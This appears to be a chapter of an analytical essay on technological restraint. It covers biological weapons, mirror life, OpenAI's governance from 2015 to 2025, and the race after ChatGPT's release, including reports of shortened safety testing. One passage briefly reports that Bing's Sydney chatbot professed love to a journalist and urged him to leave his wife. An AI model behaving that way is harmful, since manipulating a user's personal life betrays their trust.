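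The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless wanted to keep the option. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, so Nixon was giving up a weapon that might have worked, though the United States could do without it.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

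### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some tried to make germs resistant to antibiotics, something Berg's committee had asked scientists everywhere not to do to bacteria. At the end of the Asilomar conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates, who may have known nothing about the weapons, said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

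In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

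Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme until he toured their former weapons sites in late 1991 and found nothing. Sakharov thought Stalin would have been just as suspicious of American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. Inspections might have corrected Soviet beliefs about the American programme, but they might not have ended the Soviet one, because Soviet generals and scientists had their own reasons to keep it going.

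So "someone else will build it" was true of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union built more of them than the United States ever had. Yet the United States lost little by stopping. Its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, much as the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had expected a large stock of atomic bombs to do. It did not restart its offensive programme even after it learned how badly the Soviet Union had cheated, though a country with no other deterrent could not have responded so calmly.

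American restraint did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk, however, and it could not have stopped an engineered plague from escaping a Soviet laboratory and spreading around the world. A country can give up a weapon without weakening its own security and still be exposed to the danger from other countries' programmes. Nixon's decision did not weaken American security, which did not depend on matching the Soviet programme, but it removed only the danger from American laboratories.

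### How common is restraint?

Two cases can't show how often people hold back. Maas's list of about 160 possible cases is the broadest attempt to find more. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a sample. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered produced no weapons. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material.

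Other entries are not examples of restraint in any useful sense. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. Builders in England did not use mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network, and French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among officials. These cases count against the strong determinist claim that people build every useful technology as soon as they can. But an AI developer can learn little from the weavers about whether people can resist a tempting technology, because the shuttle apparently never occurred to them.

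The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. For example, it would count a company that dropped a profitable product because it might poison people in another country, but not one that dropped a product because it might bankrupt the company. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, usually to test a vaccine or treatment.

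Geoengineering, which means large-scale attempts to cool the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight, shows how hard it is to measure the incentive to develop a technology. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But most of that benefit would be spread across the world, so a country that acted alone would receive only part of it while taking much of the blame for any harmful weather that followed elsewhere. A frontier AI lab keeps a much larger share of the gains from a better model, so it may be under more pressure to proceed even if the total benefit is smaller.

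A count of cases of restraint can be too low or too high. Maas stresses that we probably miss many cases. People remember the weapons that armies used, while abandoned proposals survive in archives at best, and people who find one tend to assume that it would never have worked. But someone looking for restraint can also easily mistake weak demand for it. If a government drops a weapon because it costs too much and duplicates one it already has, but announces that it acted on principle, people are likely to remember the announcement longer than the real reasons.

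Secret breaches also inflate the count of successful restraint. A scholar listing such cases in 1976 might well have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, though it was secretly continuing its program. Some of today's examples could be wrong for the same reason, especially where nobody inspects.

No one has a list of all the tempting technologies that people might have refused, so the catalogue's 160 cases could be a large share of the total or a tiny one. The catalogue shows that restraint sometimes happens, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of restraint with AI. Cases in which one party refused a technology and another in a similar position pursued it are more useful, because the second party's efforts show that the technology was tempting. The American renunciation of biological weapons is such a case, even though the American military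 had only limited use for them.

### Mirror life

A recent attempt at restraint started before the technology existed. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life mostly uses one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts that in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They might also have few natural predators, making them hard to stop if they escaped.

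Some of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the group's members do not believe that anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, says that scientists have begun early work in that direction. The two may differ on what counts as trying to create mirror bacteria. Chemists have good reasons to make mirror proteins, which could become drugs that last longer in the body, and the same skills would help someone build a whole mirror organism. BBC Science Focus quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board as concluding in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, because laboratories have already built several of its basic parts.

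So far the effort relies mostly on persuasion and control of research money. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make mirror organisms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, as a possible step toward stronger action by governments. Scientists have kept meeting to discuss the risks, and at least some still disagree about how to treat the earlier stages of the research.

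This restraint is more ambitious than Asilomar's, since the scientists want nobody to make mirror bacteria, even carefully. So far it has also meant giving up little, because drug makers want the mirror molecules and hardly anyone needs the living bacterium. The main test will come if progress on those molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch leaves only a few steps to go, because one determined laboratory could then take them.

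### When restraint has lasted

In the cases where restraint lasted, the people who held back could do so without losing too much. Nixon still had nuclear weapons, and the geneticists expected to resume most of their experiments. Their restraint still had value, but these cases suggest that anyone who wants developers to hold back should try to make doing so less damaging to them, for example by protecting them from losing everything to a rival.

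Holding back was also easier when somebody controlled something the work required. A president could close the American weapons programme because the government owned it. The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research, and its control weakened as private money came in. Maas similarly finds that unilateral restraint has been easier when a single institution owned a technology, when the public disliked it, and when developers faced a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, which makes stopping expensive at every stage.

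Restraint among rivals lasts only if they have little to gain from cheating or expect to be caught. Geneticists had little to gain from an experiment they couldn't publish. Soviet officials could hide a weapons programme for nearly two decades, and a treaty without inspections gave them no reason to think the Americans were complying either. For AI, people can partly control whether this condition is met, because governments and companies can agree to inspections.

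Finally, the geneticists' rules could change as the evidence did. Scientists who thought the dangers were exaggerated could accept strict limits in 1975 because they expected to be able to argue for looser ones later, and within four years they had won much of that argument. The NIH loosened its rules after years of experiments and outside comment. The same flexibility would be dangerous if it let AI developers loosen a rule merely because it had become inconvenient or a competitor was catching up.

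## OpenAI from 2015 to 2025: who had the power to decide

OpenAI's founders started from the belief that nobody could stop AI, and a lawsuit has made public much of what they wrote to one another as they acted on that belief. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages released in the case and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. The messages were written as the decisions were made, but both sides chose them to support their case, and many passages are blacked out.

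### Somebody other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

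Altman claimed only that AI would arrive eventually. He gave no dates, and he clearly thought it mattered who built it, since he wanted to get there before Google. He also overlooked options between that and stopping all of humanity, such as pressing governments to set limits for everyone. Altman did tell Musk that the new lab would support all regulation, but in June he advised holding back a planned letter on the subject until the lab was under way. The founders therefore chose to start building before asking for a common rule, at a time when they had no staff or investors and could easily have reversed the order.

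The rival they feared most was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Musk later told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough in their late-night talks. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In most businesses, overestimating a rival wastes only some effort, but in a race where haste is itself dangerous, it can lead to the kind of mistake the Americans made when they overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb and the number of Soviet missiles.

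Unlike the German bomb programme, DeepMind was making a sustained effort, well funded and openly aimed at building general AI. OpenAI's founders also believed that DeepMind's success would give one person or company power over everyone else, but the emails contain little evidence for this beyond Musk's impression of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The published messages also give little sign that anyone tried to find out what limits DeepMind would accept.

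The contest for researchers began before OpenAI was announced. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone in the new lab a huge counter-offer, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's pay by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counter-offers. OpenAI still paid less than its rivals. One candidate who was close to accepting its offer of about $300,000 earned $800,000 at Facebook. Some researchers would evidently take a large pay cut for a cause they believed in.

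### Control and money

By 2017 the founders thought that progress depended heavily on computing power, which they could not afford. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 alone were about $250 million, according to Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla. In July 2017, Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder, that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and called the Chinese threat "maybe another reason to change course".

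They could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares and initial control of the board, though he said his control would soon diminish. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the founders had created OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

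Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that joining forces offered the best chance of success, but they would not accept his terms. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would give no more money until they committed to stay.

Early in 2018 OpenAI considered selling digital tokens to the public, but dropped the idea after members of its safety team objected and Musk refused to support the sale. Karpathy then warned Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that if it kept publishing its research anyway, it might be making things worse by helping Google for free. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which Musk thought was the only path with any hope. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that the other founders rejected the proposal. Musk left the board that February.

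In December he gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant beside Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI went on to raise billions, so its later success did not refute his forecast.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a new company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*.

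On paper, the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's mission before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In October 2022, when Musk complained of a "bait and switch", Altman replied that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had seen "no alternative to a structure change" given the capital they needed.

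### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

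The promise matches what the team in second place ought to do in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. But it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI, and OpenAI would not have to act as long as it believed it was ahead.

There is no public record of OpenAI ever applying the promise. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for it, since former OpenAI employees founded the company with the stated purpose of safety. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. If OpenAI believed that forecast, Anthropic was within the charter's two-year window, but OpenAI kept competing. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, the head of a company that evaluates AI models describes relations between the two chief executives as "all-out war".

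OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). In April 2026 it issued new principles that did not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. This allows for waiting, which the charter's clause did not require of a company in the lead, but it does not promise to concede the race to a rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI had apparently not withdrawn the older promise.

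### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman. Three of its six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI; the other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not. Sutskever had lost confidence in Altman and had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, as he confirmed under oath in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. These four, a majority of the board, announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no details. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

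Neither investors nor employees had a legal right to overrule the directors. Microsoft had paid for most of OpenAI's growth but had no seat on the board. Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with his supporters, but on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

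On Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

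The board could appoint a new chief executive, but it could not make anybody work for him. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held commercial rights to its technology and could offer its staff jobs. Those rights were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, a condition that apparently ended in April 2026 without having been met (Willison, 2026). Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at a board that would not explain itself. We can't know from their letter how many would have left.

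Musk told Sutskever and Brockman in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. In 2023 the employees threatened to leave together, with a job waiting for each of them. This gave them a power that Joseph Rotblat lacked when he left Los Alamos alone, and it was enough to defeat a board with full legal control.

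The directors could still have refused to give way and let the company collapse. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025) recounts a meeting after the dismissal at which someone said that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the charter, since OpenAI had promised to put humanity first. But the collapse would not have stopped the work, because Microsoft was ready to employ the same people to continue it without the charter or a nonprofit in control. The claim that "someone else will build it" was true that week largely because of Microsoft's decision. If Satya Nadella, its chief executive, had declined to hire them, the staff would have had to scatter or find new backers, and the board would have been much harder to defeat.

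The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to doing what the charter describes, but there is no sign that the directors thought Anthropic was about to build AGI. They had just dismissed their chief executive and needed someone to run the company. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea. The talks soon failed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". He named Toner as the director who had suggested the merger, but Marketing AI Institute reports that she publicly disputed this.

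A law firm that investigated the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. No one has established that it was an attempt to slow AI down. A board that did want to slow down could prepare better by explaining its reasons and winning over some of the staff first, but it would still face employees and investors who stood to lose a lot of money.

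### Who holds which rights since 2025

Investors used their money to change OpenAI's structure. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, with no cap on profits. OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October it reached an agreement with them that divided the main rights as follows.

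| Right | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the company directly | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace them |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors | Ordinary shares with no cap |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the cap | About a quarter of the shares |
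| Stopping a release on safety grounds | The nonprofit's board | A safety committee of the Foundation |
| Microsoft | A capped share of profits | About 27 percent of the shares |

The Foundation therefore kept the power that the board had used against Altman. It may find that power awkward to use, because at first nearly the same people sat on both boards, and the value of its shares now depends on the company's success. As a public benefit corporation, the company must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but The Conversation points out that the company's board decides how to weigh them.

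The attorneys general used their authority over a charity's assets to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, against the wishes of investors and, at first, of OpenAI's own managers. They had no say in whether OpenAI trained a particular model.

Musk asked a federal court to undo the restructuring. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it in advance. She called it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and saw signs that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later let the case go to trial, partly because of a diary Brockman kept in 2017, The Republic reports. TBPN Digest's *Elon vs. OpenAI* (2026) quotes Brockman as writing that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the company without Musk.

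At the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Ruwitch (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and that it had needed a commercial structure to pay for advanced AI, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) describes. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted this finding and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not consider whether the founders had broken their promises, so the verdict does not support OpenAI's claim that it had to change to survive.

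### Whether the founders had another path

The argument that OpenAI had to take investors is strongest for 2019. By then it had spent two years looking for money, and donors had given a small fraction of what Google could spend. Even Musk, who later sued over OpenAI's change of structure, had told the other founders that they needed billions a year. Anyone trying to match Google would probably have needed investors of some kind.

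But the founders had chosen to try to match Google. They wrote in the charter that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This was a reasonable judgement about how to do good, but other people in their place could have judged differently. A smaller lab might have raised enough money. In September 2017 Altman said that Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large philanthropic fund, might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and mentioned a figure of $100 million. Karnofsky had not committed to this. The sum would not have paid for a rival to DeepMind, but it would have paid for several years of safety research, which Google could have copied without making the race more dangerous.

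Despite the competition, the founders also had considerable choice about the form of the company. They turned down Musk's terms, a sale of tokens and attachment to Tesla, though each could have brought in money. If Sutskever and Brockman had kept their doubts to themselves in September 2017, Musk might well have gained control of OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concludes that the trial revealed the outsize ambitions of the few billionaires steering AI. The emails partly support this, because Musk and Altman argued at length about who would be in charge. According to Desmarais, Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Such ambition can drive a race even when the market does not require one.

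It is harder to say what would have happened if they had never started. One reader comments in the *OpenAI Email Archives* that Musk dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competition before. That is plausible, since a close rival makes a race more dangerous. But Facebook and other parts of Google were also investing heavily in AI, and computing was getting cheaper for everyone. Someone else might have founded a similar lab, though perhaps some years later, and perhaps without persuading so many of the best researchers that joining a race was responsible.

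The founders were freest in 2015, when giving up the plan would have disappointed only a handful of people. They then raised money from Microsoft and paid their employees partly in shares, so by 2023 hundreds of people and one of the world's largest companies had a strong interest in keeping OpenAI going. Much of the pressure to continue came from commitments the founders had made themselves.

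## The release of ChatGPT and Google's response

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot they were keeping from the public. Within four months, both had released theirs. Staff at all three companies have since described their thinking at the time, some under oath.

### Why Google and Anthropic waited

Google had announced a conversational model called Meena in January 2020, but said that year that it was not offering a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and by the autumn of 2022 outsiders could try it only through a tightly restricted app. Two of LaMDA's engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left by then, reportedly because Google would not release their work, and had started their own chatbot company.

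Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively". They worried that a chatbot could damage Google's reputation by giving answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. They also said that Google's models were as capable as OpenAI's.

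Both men were explaining why a much smaller company had beaten them, so they had a reason to make the delay sound prudent. But the statement about Meena was already nearly three years old, which suggests that the caution was genuine. Google also lost little by waiting, as long as no rival's chatbot became popular. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them.

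Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as part of a policy of caution about demonstrating new capabilities. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. NDTV reports that in February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race, that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

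The later version makes Anthropic look better, but it is consistent with the earlier one. In both, the decision depended on what other companies had released. Anthropic was holding Claude back to avoid advancing the public state of the art, and that reason would no longer apply once someone else advanced it.

### OpenAI's decision

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it already had a much better model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 and was preparing to release early the next year. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model family that developers could already use. OpenAI had given this version some further training in conversation and added a chat window.

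OpenAI's executives were not excited about ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Greg Brockman as telling Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to Forbes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised tools, and returned to it only when those failed to catch on inside the company. A few weeks before the launch, the executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* reports that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled people being unsure whether it was the right thing to do or worth their time. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), staff describe a debate about whether to wait for GPT-4, followed by a two-week sprint to get the chatbot ready.

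OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and seems to have meant it. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched.

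OpenAI's executives told staff that they were releasing ChatGPT when they did because they wanted to see how people used a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. Unnamed employees told The Atlantic that OpenAI had also heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and wanted to release one first. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which summarises a later article in the same magazine, gives both motives and adds that some staff worried the product wasn't ready. No published document from the time confirms the worry about Anthropic, but the executives' own accounts don't rule it out.

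If the report is right, OpenAI was correct that Anthropic had a chatbot. But Anthropic had had it for months and was deliberately not releasing it. Arthur Compton made a similar mistake in 1942, when he inferred from what German physicists knew that Germany would build a bomb. Rumours of a rival's new product spread easily, but it is much harder for outsiders to learn that the rival has decided not to release it. Anthropic could have announced that it was holding Claude back, but that would also have revealed that Claude was good enough to be worth holding back.

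OpenAI's board took no part in the decision to release ChatGPT, so the only body that could have overruled the executives had no chance to do so. Helen Toner, then a director, said in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated under oath that the directors had found out through social media, in a video that Elon Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026 (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). Altman told the same jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, though he was answering a broader attack on his honesty. Executives who regarded ChatGPT as a low-key preview may have thought the launch too minor to mention.

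### The response

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 21 December 2022 | The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |
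| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of its two main AI laboratories |

The New York Times described the alarm among Google's managers, who moved teams from other work to AI products, as a "code red". Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself, though others at Google might have used the phrase in emails. An internal presentation that the newspaper described in January 2023 is better evidence of a change of policy. It proposed a "Green Lane" to speed up reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and said Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

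Eight weeks before Google announced Bard, Pichai and Dean had called LaMDA too risky to release. Bard ran on a smaller version of the same model. Google had not solved the problem of false answers in that time, but it had more to lose by waiting now that millions of people were using a competitor.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was eager to compete with Google. Bing had a tiny share of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose from an embarrassing answer and much to gain if searchers switched. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Nadella was openly trying to start a race, whereas executives usually say that their rivals force them into one.

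Both products had problems almost immediately. An advertisement for Bard showed it incorrectly stating that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) describes Pichai facing questions from his staff a few weeks later, while the head of Bard insisted that the product was "not search".

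Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Brockman as saying of such incidents, "This is the pain of learning." Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges, then gradually raised the cap.

Google's reputation suffered much as Dean had feared, yet the company went ahead with Bard. That April, Bloomberg cited unnamed employees who said a manager responsible for AI ethics had overruled reviewers on her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who had approved a limited experiment.

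Google then combined Google Brain, its research group in California, with DeepMind in London, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. OpenAI's founders had started the company in 2015 to keep Hassabis from dominating AI, but ChatGPT, its most successful product, led Google to give him more researchers, more computing power and a more urgent commercial task.

### Whether safety testing got shorter

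GPT-4 is a poor example of competition shortening safety work. OpenAI says it finished training the model in August 2022 and spent more than six of the seven months before its release making it safer. About half of those seven months came after ChatGPT's launch, so the new race did not visibly hurry the release, though Microsoft was already using the model in Bing five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Even so, The Atlantic reports that the release frustrated OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making models follow instructions and avoid harmful or false output.

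OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing took nine days and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. Both accounts rely mainly on unnamed people. The timing supports the Journal's account, since the conference began on 14 May. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it "didn't cut corners" on safety.

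In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to assess its most powerful models, down from months. One of the eight, who had tested GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later it released its o3 model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that a longer effort would probably have found higher performance.

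Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit have since testified about OpenAI's safety work. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, Futurism reports. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, said that the company had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that it dissolved her team in 2024. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer also asked an expert on nonprofits to assume, for the sake of argument, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The jury never ruled on the lawyer's claim.

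Neither this testimony nor the published dates show how long OpenAI tested its models. The months between training and release also include work on the product, and a company can begin testing before training ends. GPT-4o was a smaller step beyond its predecessor than GPT-4 had been, so it may have needed less testing. A company that releases models more often will usually spend less time testing each one, even if it does the same amount of testing per year.

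Still, OpenAI probably gave testers less time in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022. Several independent reports describe such a change, and METR made its complaint under its own name. The evidence that competition was the reason is weaker. It rests on the timing of GPT-4o and the accounts of unnamed staff, and a company with no rival might also have hurried to please investors or customers. The clearest written evidence is OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025, which allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

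### How free each company was

OpenAI was under the least pressure. It had Microsoft's money and a stronger model, GPT-4, almost ready, and some of its executives doubted that ChatGPT was worth releasing. As far as the company knew, if it waited for GPT-4 it would lose only some data about how people chat. A rumour about Anthropic may have hurried OpenAI, but no rival was taking its customers.

By February 2023 Google had more to lose, but it still had options. It could have kept Bard in testing until it made fewer mistakes, although this would have hurt its share price and staff morale somewhat. It could also have released Bard without loosening its reviews. Anthropic waited longer than Google to announce a product. It had held back to avoid advancing the public state of the art, but that reason no longer applied because OpenAI had already advanced it.

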